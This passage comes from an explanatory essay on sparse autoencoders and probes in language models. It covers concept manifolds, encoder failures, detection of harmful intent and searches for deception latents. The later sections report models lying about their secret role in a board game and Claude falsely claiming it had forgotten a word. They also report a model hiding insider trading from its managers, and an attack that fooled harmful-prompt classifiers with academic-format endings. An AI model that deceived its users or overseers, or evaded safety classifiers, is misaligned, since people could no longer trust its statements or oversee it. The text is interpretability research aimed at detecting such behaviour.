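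Days of the week may not be continuous in this way. Olah suggested that one sign of continuity would be a model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported such shifts in Mistral 7B, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that they are small. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding words like "very rainy" moved a day about as far as adding a time did. When they pushed the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In almost 50,000 passages of web text ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

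If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents describe the days of the week quite well, and the dictionary leaves out only their order. The case for continuous shapes is probably stronger for quantities such as temperature, which have values in between.

### Do SAEs capture concept manifolds?

In this literature, a manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional shape, such as a line, a circle or a helix, along which a concept's value changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) studies how dictionaries represent such shapes. In the paper's definition, a dictionary captures a shape if a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, where k is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the shape. For a circle, k is 2 because the circle lies in a plane, even though a single angle is enough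 to give a position on it.

They distinguish two ways of falling short, both of which still preserve the shape.

- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, and different stretches share almost no latents. The seven day latents are an example.
- **Dilution:** several latents fire at each point, neighbouring points share many of them, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

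Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if k latents span the right space, the reconstruction is good and no two latents in the dictionary point in directions that are too similar. For a circle, every cosine similarity has to be below 1/3. The seven day-of-the-week latents break this condition because neighbouring ones have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

Their test measures how many latents are needed to reconstruct each shape. They pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explains the most remaining variance, and set all the others to zero. They then measure how much of the shape's variance the chosen latents reproduce. If a dictionary captures a circle, two latents should be enough, but this standard is slightly too strict for most SAEs. Latents that can't be negative need at least three directions to reach every point around a circle centred on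 zero. In general, k dimensions can require k + 1 latents.

They first tried this on artificial data, where each activation was the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes. TopK dictionaries came closest to capturing the shapes at K = 4. A lower K scattered each shape across unrelated latents, and a higher K led to dilution. They then trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and years. As they allowed more latents, the variance explained kept rising well past k, as expected under dilution. This result is an average over concepts and SAE types, so some dictionaries may have captured some shapes.

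Most of the dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit of a year and others that responded to the decade. Someone looking for 1987 might find one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Each would look like a poor match, though together they identify the year.

Bhalla and colleagues think that many disappointing results with SAEs come from expecting one latent per concept, when the information is in groups of latents. Their evidence supports this only for the part of the activation that the SAE reproduces. They analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance, so their argument doesn't cover the remaining variance, which is less than 15%.

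Finding the groups without labelled examples is difficult. One comparison tested five measures on three concepts. Measuring how similar the latents' directions are, as Engels and colleagues had done for the circle, failed to group them correctly. Measures of which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better. A method based on these measures recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found a group nobody had looked for, about measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, the comparison used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups this way as possible but unreliable.

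### When the encoder fails to switch a latent on

A dictionary can contain the right direction and still give a misleading result, because the encoder determines which latents fire. Finding the best few latents for an activation is a separate search problem, which an SAE's encoder replaces with a single weighted sum and threshold for each latent.

Suppose a two-dimensional model has three latents, for dialogue along (1, 0), money along (0, 1) and deception along (0.6, 0.8). Dialogue and money can reach a strength of 10, and a deceptive text has a strength of 5, which gives the activation (3, 4). This point lies inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). A ReLU latent fires on one side of a straight line, and any line with (3, 4) on its firing side has at least one of the corners there too. The deception latent must therefore either miss this text or also fire on a zero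 activation, on dialogue at full strength or on money at full strength.

If the deception latent fails to fire on a deceptive text, the dialogue and money latents can fire at 3 and 4 instead. The reconstruction is then exact, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the miss. A method that searched for the sparsest explanation would choose the deception latent, because its activation of 5 is lower than the total of 7 for the other two. But that choice could be wrong, because a text with dialogue at 3, money at 4 and no deception would produce exactly the same model activation.

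Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on some inputs. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The paper also shows that the active latents are nearly unique when the latents that occur in the data are distinct enough from each other.

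*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder can find only concepts that fit its geometry. ReLU and JumpReLU latents can detect a concept only if a straight boundary separates it from everything else. TopK compares latents with each other, which helps in the example. If the encoder weights equal the directions, the three latents score 3, 4 and 5 on the deceptive text, and with K = 1 the right one fires. But with K = 2, the deception latent would also fire on strong dialogue, where the scores are 10, 0 and 6. Hindupur and colleagues point out that a fixed K makes TopK a poor fit for concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions. They designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both limits, but when Bhalla and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the five standard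 types.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much of the problem comes from the encoder. They used artificial activations with known directions, about 60 of them active at a time. They trained SAEs, kept the dictionaries fixed, and replaced the encoder with a procedure that optimised the latent activations separately for each input. The table gives the correlation with the true activations before and after this replacement.

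| SAE | True directions | Match between learned and true directions | Correlation with the encoder | Correlation after optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | about 9,000 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most of the remaining errors came from the encoder when the dictionary was good, but a better way of choosing latents hardly helped when the dictionary was poor, because it lacked the right directions.

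On real activations, the gain was small. In their dark matter study, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with a step-by-step search that used the same number of latents. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Real dictionaries may therefore resemble the lower rows of the table. But an encoder that always missed one rare latent, such as the one for deception, would barely change the total unexplained variance.

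### Lost or scattered

These problems call for different remedies, because the information ends up in different places.

| Situation | Where the information is | What could still find it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has no latent for the concept, and others barely respond | In x and e, hardly at all in z | A dense probe on x, or a wider or specialised dictionary |
| The concept lies on a circle or other shape | In z, spread over many latents | A k-sparse probe with enough latents, or groups of latents that fire together |
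| The right direction is in the dictionary, but the encoder leaves its latent at zero | In x, and perhaps in the activations of other latents | Comparing latent directions with a probe's, or optimising the activations for each input |
| No straight boundary separates the concept from others | In x, and mixed with other concepts in z | A nonlinear classifier on x |

Someone with labelled examples can often tell whether a concept is missing from the reconstruction or spread over many latents, for instance by comparing a probe trained on the activation x with one trained on the reconstruction x̂. Without examples, the distinction has little practical value, because a person reading one description at a time would probably overlook a concept spread over forty latents.

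## Why do dense probes detect concepts that latents do not?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of probes on x and x̂ for harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for help with something harmful. They found that a dense probe on one layer of a Gemma model recognised harmful intent almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt that its training examples did not include. No single latent in their original dictionaries did nearly as well. Someone searching those dictionaries for a harmful-intent latent would probably have given up, even though the layer contained the information.

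### The harmful-intent study

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so the team tested SAEs on a practical task. They expected a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents to hold up better on new kinds of prompt than a dense probe, which has thousands of weights and can therefore pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

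The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, two collections of requests to language models. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful prompts, which kept the label "harmful" whether or not the model refused. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones by wrapping them in another task, such as counting the words in the request.

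To test the probes on new kinds of prompt, they kept some of these tricks out of training. The training examples used four jailbreaks, including one that asks the model to play a character in a television show, and the test examples used two others. Test prompts also asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capitals or list synonyms for its key words, which no training prompt did. The test prompts came from different collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples of the new kinds.

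The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Using the highest value anywhere in the prompt worked about as well as using the value on the marker that ends the user's turn.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on x | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Single latent | does not fit even the training examples | worse than the dense probe |
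| k-sparse probe | nearly perfect with about 20 latents | distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on x̂ | 0.002 below the probe on x | 0.048 below the probe on x |

An AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of 1,000 pairs. A loss of 0.048 raises that to about 1 in 20. The reconstruction lost almost no AUROC on familiar prompts, so a researcher who tested only those would have concluded that the SAE preserved the concept.

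Smith and colleagues suspected that the problem was the SAEs' training data, which consisted of the chat model's activations on ordinary pretraining text, without any of the model's replies. Training the SAEs further on real conversations closed about half the gap between the latent probes and the dense probe, and the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some cases. For probes on x̂, the loss on new kinds of prompt fell from 0.048 to 0.039. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data gave similar results. Neither resetting some of the latents before the additional training nor adding the probe's own prompts to the training text made a clear difference.

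While inspecting the latents that best separated the study's two training sets, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. This favoured the dense probe, which, without the SAE, would presumably have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new prompts. The latents were useful for finding faults in the data, but less useful for detecting the concept.

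Harmful intent has also been easy to read from activations in other work. Linear probes in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) predicted harmfulness before the model began its reply, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data. Early and late layers both gave about 0.9, though results varied between model families.

### A test on 113 tasks

Harmful intent could be an unusual concept, so the broader study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) is better evidence of how common the gap is. Their 113 tasks included some they expected to be hard, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each prompt.

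They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had good methods. They started with five ordinary methods that work on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual dense probe), boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the list and repeated the procedure. Choosing the method on validation data guards against trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever does best on the test.

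With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average test performance. An extra option can hurt because the procedure selects methods on a limited validation set, where a method can score best by luck and then do worse on the test set.

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for an advantage in four situations that make dense probes hard to train.

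- **Few examples:** between 2 and 1,024 in total.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels randomly flipped.
- **Changed inputs:** eight tasks with test examples that differed from the training data, for instance because they were in another language.

SAE probes gave no overall improvement in any of the settings tested. In the settings with wrong labels or changed inputs, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the researchers dropped the selection step and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression generalised better to changed inputs.

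One of those tasks was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and did not fire on the French version. Someone searching only in English would have counted this latent as a success, though it detects something much narrower than the idea of a living room.

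They also checked whether irrelevant latents had made the SAE probes fail. For three tasks, they had a language model rank the eight chosen latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. Both gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC when the inputs changed.

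Probes did better with more latents and with higher-L0 dictionaries, while dictionary width made little difference. Newer types of SAE seemed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a list of a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage over raw activations, so their result doesn't directly measure how many concepts a dictionary lacks.

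### Looking at the whole prompt

Latents perform best in experiments that use every token. In max-pooling, the researcher records each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and trains the probe on these maxima.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, using prompts related to biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and the SAEs on extra biology text. Max-pooled latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic test sets, but raw activations did better on the test set that the team called "human". Latents had their clearest advantage when the team translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On those prompts,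 latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran a similar comparison at OpenAI, using a dictionary of about half a million latents for GPT-4o. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting false answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled latents generally beat a dense probe on the last token, but max-pooling hurt on the sentiment task when training examples were scarce. They think the last token already held most of the signal for sentiment and the other tokens mainly added noise.

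In two of four tests, probes on Tillman and Mossing's latents generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes with similar scores on familiar data. The latent probes did especially badly when trained on English and tested on other languages, the opposite of the result for biology prompts. One possible reason is that the SAE in the biology study was trained on a mix of 90% biology data, while Tillman and Mossing used no text chosen for their tasks.

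Both comparisons let the dense probes use the whole prompt by max-pooling each dimension of the raw activations separately. This is a weak method because a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Suppose a concept lies along (0.6, 0.8) in a model with two-dimensional activations. A prompt whose tokens have activations (4, 3) and (0, 0) contains the concept, because the first token scores 4.8 along that direction. A prompt with (4, −3) and (−4, 3) does not, because both tokens score zero. Max-pooling turns both prompts into (4, 3), so no probe on the pooled values can tell them apart.

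Kantamneni and colleagues built a better dense probe for whole prompts. It learns two directions, q and v. The direction v scores each token for the concept, and q determines how much each token counts. For a prompt with T tokens, the probe computes

score = a₁(x₁·v) + … + a_T(x_T·v),

where the weight of token t is

a_t = e^(x_t·q) / (e^(x₁·q) + … + e^(x_T·q)).

The weights add up to 1, and a token with a high x·q gets most of the weight. This is called attention pooling because language models combine information from different tokens in a similar way.

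SAE probes beat dense probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the latents were max-pooled but the dense probes still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between last-token and pooled methods, with attention pooling for the dense probes. Pooling therefore gives latents a real advantage on some tasks, but more than half of the apparent gain came from comparing them with dense probes that could not pool.

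Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE classifiers did better than dense ones on safety-related tasks. The SAE classifiers pooled over tokens, used every latent and reduced each activation to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the dense probes in that study used only one token, and that reducing activations to on or off did not help much in their own experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the two studies differ in models, data and how they select latents, so the choice of dense probe may not explain the whole disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested attention-pooled probes on the OpenAI tasks.

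Tillman and Mossing found another way to strengthen a dense probe. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token of the extended prompt. This probe needed fewer training examples than the others and generalised well. However, it may not show what the model represents when it reads the text alone, since asking about violence may make the model work out something it otherwise would not.

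### A better dictionary and a limit on dense probes

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the gap comes from how SAEs learn. It compares a TopK SAE with an older method that alternates between finding each input's latent activations by repeated optimisation and improving the dictionary. The comparison used eight text-classification datasets, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and about 16,000 latents for each method.

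| Classifier's input | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations from the older method | 95.8% |
| Raw activations | 95.6% |
| TopK SAE latents | 94.6% |

The older method beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. The differences are small and the tasks are fairly easy, such as identifying a language or the sentiment of a review. The result shows that sparse activations needn't be worse than raw activations for detecting a known concept. It doesn't show whether a person could find the relevant latents by reading their descriptions.

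Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that dense probes can miss concepts that a model represents along a direction. The earlier case of h = f₁ − f₂, which a ReLU reads better than any weighted sum, is a small example. For a million features with 100 active at once, they estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features and a linear one needs about 20,000. These estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which is between the two estimates.

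In experiments on artificial data, a dense probe often learned a shortcut. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training, the probe can learn to detect feature 1 partly from feature 2, and then fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. With up to 500 features, the older dictionary method was right on 92% of such new combinations and the dense probe on 83%. Accuracy was about 97% when the true directions were known. But the older method failed to learn a good dictionary once there were many thousands of features, far fewer than the millions that a language model may have. So a dense probe is currently the better tool in most cases, but a failed dense probe, like a failed search of the latents, doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

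### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for why the dense probe detected harmful intent better than their latents did, and guessed that more than one contributed. Each explanation predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks the concept | A probe on x̂ does worse than one on x, even if its training examples include the new kinds of prompt |
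| The concept is spread over many latents | A probe on x̂ does as well as one on x, and k-sparse probes catch up as k grows |
| The model has no single feature for the concept | Better dictionaries contain the ingredients, but never one latent that matches |
| The dense probe relies on correlates | The dense probe fails on examples where the correlate and the concept come apart |

**The dictionary lacks the concept.** The loss of 0.048 on x̂ and the benefit of additional chat data both support this explanation. But the experiment did not include the decisive test, in which the probe on x̂ is also trained on the new kinds of prompt. The probe saw only familiar prompts, where several directions in x̂ may have worked equally well. It could have learned one that fails elsewhere, even if x̂ also contained a direction that generalises. Rarity in the SAE's training text also can't be the full explanation,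 since adding the probe's own prompts to that text did not help.

A probe on the reconstruction error e can mislead as a test of whether the dictionary lacks a concept. When Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the latents and the error together, it matched one trained on raw activations in cases where latents alone had done worse. But a classifier on the error alone did about as well as the others. They suspect that shrinkage from the L1 penalty is responsible. With λ = 5, for example, a concept of strength 12.5 leaves 2.5 in e. A probe could then find the concept in the error even though the dictionary has a good latent for it. The test is easier to interpret for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which avoid this shrinkage.

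**The concept is spread over many latents.** In the harmful-intent study, a probe on five latents came close to the dense probe, and one on about 20 could fit the training examples. Harmful intent therefore seems to be spread over a modest number of latents in these dictionaries, perhaps partly because of splitting and absorption. The remaining gap on new prompts is harder to explain this way. Adding latents gives the probe access to more of the concept, but also to more latents that fit the training prompts by accident. Tillman and Mossing detected harassment about as well with ten latents as with a thousand when they had plenty of training examples.

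**The model has no single feature for the concept.** A dense probe can combine many weak cues into an excellent classifier. Suppose that a model represents 200 separate properties, such as urgency, secrecy or a mention of weapons, and each is on average slightly stronger in harmful prompts, by 0.3 standard deviations. If the cues are independent and normally distributed, the average of m of them separates the classes by 0.3√m standard deviations. The AUROC is then

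Φ(0.3√m / √2),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

| Cues combined | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.999 |

The dense probe would be almost perfect even though the model had no representation of harmful intent, and a dictionary with a latent for each of the 200 properties would be complete. The actual results for harmful intent don't fit a case this extreme, because five latents would then have done much worse than the dense probe. A mixture of five or ten stronger properties would fit the results better.

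Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind study, expects that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't mainly a question about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that he would have accepted latents doing slightly worse than dense probes. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model.

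A third possibility, raised in the same discussion, is that the model may have a concept close to the benchmark's definition of harmful intent but not identical to it. A latent that tracked the model's version perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The Othello network's concepts of "mine" and "yours" are a clear example of such a mismatch. To test for it, the commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the benchmark's label. If a latent predicted refusals better than the probe did, that would suggest the latent was closer to the concept the model uses.

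**On some tasks, the dense probe relies on correlates of the concept.** Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT text, in which ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period and human texts more often ended in a space. The latent that differed most between the two fired mostly on punctuation. Their dense probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over general text.

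Bricken and colleagues exploited such a correlate to fool their own classifiers. In the training data, a latent for academic paper formatting was associated with harmless prompts. They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier on latents and the one on raw activations both classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless.

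A latent can also track a concept more closely than a dense probe does. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text did no better than the dense probe over the whole dataset, but on the sentences with wrong labels it agreed with the corrected labels much more often. The dense probe had learned from the mistaken labels, which were not used to train the SAE.

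The dense probe for harmful intent probably did not rely only on quirks of its training set, because it also scored well on new kinds of prompt. It also had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless tasks that contained the same words. But it could still have relied on something other than harmful intent that all the harmful prompts shared. For example, the description of the data suggests that jailbreaks never accompanied harmless prompts. If so, recognising jailbreaks in general would have raised the score. Testing the probe on harmless questions phrased as jailbreaks would show how much of the score depended on this.

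### What a working probe proves

If a dense probe separates new examples well, the layer's activations contain information correlated with the concept, and a single weighted sum can extract it. A failed dictionary search is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks this information. But the model may not have a feature that corresponds to the probe's direction, and later layers may not use the information.

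Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe detects with what affects the model's answers. They instructed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used an existing layer 20 probe for whether a statement is true. They ranked about 16,000 latents by how well each latent's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the latent's activation. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is well above the two or three expected by chance.

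Next, they subtracted the contributions of selected latents from the activations and left everything else, including the reconstruction error, in place. Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing the same number of latents that were only on the probe's list changed about 6% of answers, and removing random latents changed about 1%. The probe's output showed the opposite pattern, with a relative change of 0.24 when they removed latents that were only on its list and 0.05 when they removed the shared ones.

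Some of this difference comes from the design, because the shared latents were chosen partly for their strong influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half. They then chose 16 latents by how much each contributed to the probe's output, which takes into account how strongly a latent fired as well as its direction. Removing these changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 latents whose directions were closest to the probe's. The probe did help find latents that affected the answers, but comparing directions alone worked poorly, so a dictionary search that uses a probe should also take activations into account.

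Changing a model's behaviour by moving its activations along the probe's direction isn't proof either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on real text, although later layers would respond to it strongly. A researcher takes the activation of a true statement, (1, 0), and replaces its component along (1, 1)/√2 with the component from a false one, (−1, 0). The component along that direction falls from about 0.71 to −0.71, so the new activation is

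(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1).

The second dimension is now −1, and the model's answer changes. The direction also works as a probe, since its values are positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Yet the model never used the second dimension before the experiment, and it never used the first at all.

Editing a feature in the model's activations may not change the answer even if the model uses that feature, because another part of the network can carry the same information. To show that the model uses what a probe detects, researchers need to check that the edited activations resemble those from real text, and test other routes by which the information could reach the answer.

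## What happened when researchers searched for deception?

Researchers have searched dictionaries for deception several times since 2024, and their results seem to conflict. In one game, latents with "deception" in their labels did not activate when models lied. In another, a latent for acts of deception distinguished deceivers from honest players fairly well. Some of the conflict comes from the word "deception", which can refer to a subject, a kind of statement, an aim or a strategy, and a dictionary could have a separate latent for each.

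### What "deception" can refer to

| What the search is for | Where its latent should fire | A case it should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Text about lying | A review of a film about a con man | A lie told without any mention of lying |
| False statements | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", even as an honest mistake | A true remark meant to mislead |
| An intention to mislead | A suspect who changes the subject to avoid a question | A legal definition of fraud |
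| One strategy in one setting | A game player who lies about which room they were in | A trader who hides the reason for a trade |

In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied language models playing the game of that name, in which two secret impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught. They define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any action or statement, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage. An impostor who steers the discussion towards true but irrelevant facts is therefore deceiving without lying. They also call hallucination an example of lying without deception, which fits their definition of lying poorly, because a model that makes up a fact may not intend to say anything false.

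Much of the deception in such games may involve no lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that the models deceived mainly by equivocating. A latent that tracked false statements perfectly would not activate on most of that deception.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) separately labels whether each player's role in such games is deceptive and whether each statement is false given what the player knows. With both labels, researchers can compare impostors with crewmates when both are telling the truth. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had models replay the situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. This produced 1,616 false statements by crewmates, a quarter of the dataset. But these crewmates were instructed to lie, so a latent for obeying such instructions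 could be mistaken for a latent for lying.

### The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched for a concept mainly by examining the latents that were most active on prompts about it. They often discarded latents that also fired on contrasting prompts. For some searches, Claude wrote the prompts, such as ones about AI systems that pretend to be good. Besides the latents for treacherous turns and biding one's time, they found one for influence and manipulation and another for secrecy.

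The passages that activate these latents are mostly about people and companies. In those for treacherous turns, for example, a buyer changes the terms once a deal is complete, and a prosecutor breaks a promise after a confession. So the latents respond to deception, at least as a subject. They can also affect what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it would lie to the user and keep a secret.

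The researchers also studied a false statement by Claude. They asked it to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a language model can't do this. Among the latents active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Holding this latent at twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Holding a latent for openness and honesty at a high value also produced an accurate answer.

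Someone searching the labels for "deception" would have had no reason to look at a latent for dilemmas. Templeton and colleagues see finding such unexpected latents as an advantage of dictionaries over probes, since a probe needs examples of a concept someone has already thought of. However, it isn't clear that Claude's reply was deceptive in any sense beyond being false. The model may have just produced the reply that usually follows a polite request. If so, a search for an intention to mislead should find nothing, even with a perfect dictionary.

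Templeton and colleagues warn that these latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. Its training text contains many stories of betrayal, so they would expect the model to represent betrayal. They think it is more useful to ask when the latents activate. If a latent for lying mostly shows that the model has read about liars, failing to find one is also weak evidence about whether the model lies.

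### The Secret Agenda

The most direct negative result comes from *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a September preprint by four independent researchers. They adapted a board game in which one player is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins by getting elected president. They gave each model the rules and a written record of five rounds and part of a sixth. The model is the leader, most of the other players have just nominated it, and two of them ask directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The model is told that the rules forbid lying in speeches, but that nobody enforces this and the new president can pardon it.

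All 38 models lied about their side at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. In a version that called the two sides Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once openly said it was aligned with the Liars. Renaming the sides Snails and Slugs to remove the politics made little difference, and all six models tested on that version lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then searched the labels of a public dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2, using words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They name four latents that did not activate on most of the lies. Their labels were about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The results were similar on a few examples from an earlier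 experiment, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid its use of insider information from its managers.

This is roughly what one would expect if the labels describe texts about lying. In one game, Gemma 2 generated a speech in which it claimed to be "unequivocally" a Liberal and promised transparency. The speech is a lie only because of the role the model was assigned, and it does not mention lying. There is no particular reason to expect a latent that responds to news stories about dishonest politicians to fire on it.

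DeLeeuw and colleagues also don't report how many lies each latent fired on, or its activations on truthful speeches. They don't say whether the silent latents fired on an ordinary story about betrayal. Firing on one would have shown that the latents worked. Their appendix describes two of the supposedly silent latents as "consistently flagged", but doesn't make clear whether they were flagged by the keyword search or because they fired on the lies.

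### Steering more than 100 latents

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by changing latents in Llama 3.3 70B, using a dictionary and an online tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They chose more than 100 latents by hand, for deception, scheming, identity and related subjects. The model, playing the Slug leader, still claimed to be a Snail. The tool itself worked, since changing a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

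There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up a latent for people who fall for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise had not, which suggests that at least one latent with a relevant label had some influence on lying.

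The failures to stop the lie are weaker evidence than the number 100 makes them seem. Suppressing a latent reveals little if it is already inactive, as most of the deception latents were in the Gemma 2 dictionary, or if other latents carry the same information. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that some changes that broke the model's play may have affected both lying and abilities it needed for the game.

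### Insider trading

In the same preprint, the dictionaries seemed to do better when the researchers ignored the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted Llama 70B's responses into those that carried out a trade, those that found a trade but did not carry it out, and refusals, which included everything else. They compared each latent's average activation on trades and refusals, and plotted the responses in two dimensions. In dictionaries for an 8B and a 70B Llama model, the trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters.

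The two groups of responses differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied, although DeLeeuw and colleagues call them deceptive and compliant. A model that trades on a tip and openly admits it counts as deceptive, and one that refuses for a false reason counts as compliant. The latents that differed most between the groups were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. They probably differ because one group contains trade orders.

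The method would also find differences by chance. At a significance level of one in a thousand, around 65 of the roughly 65,000 latents would differ between two random groups. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test the selected latents on new responses. The clusters are therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries contain anything about deception.

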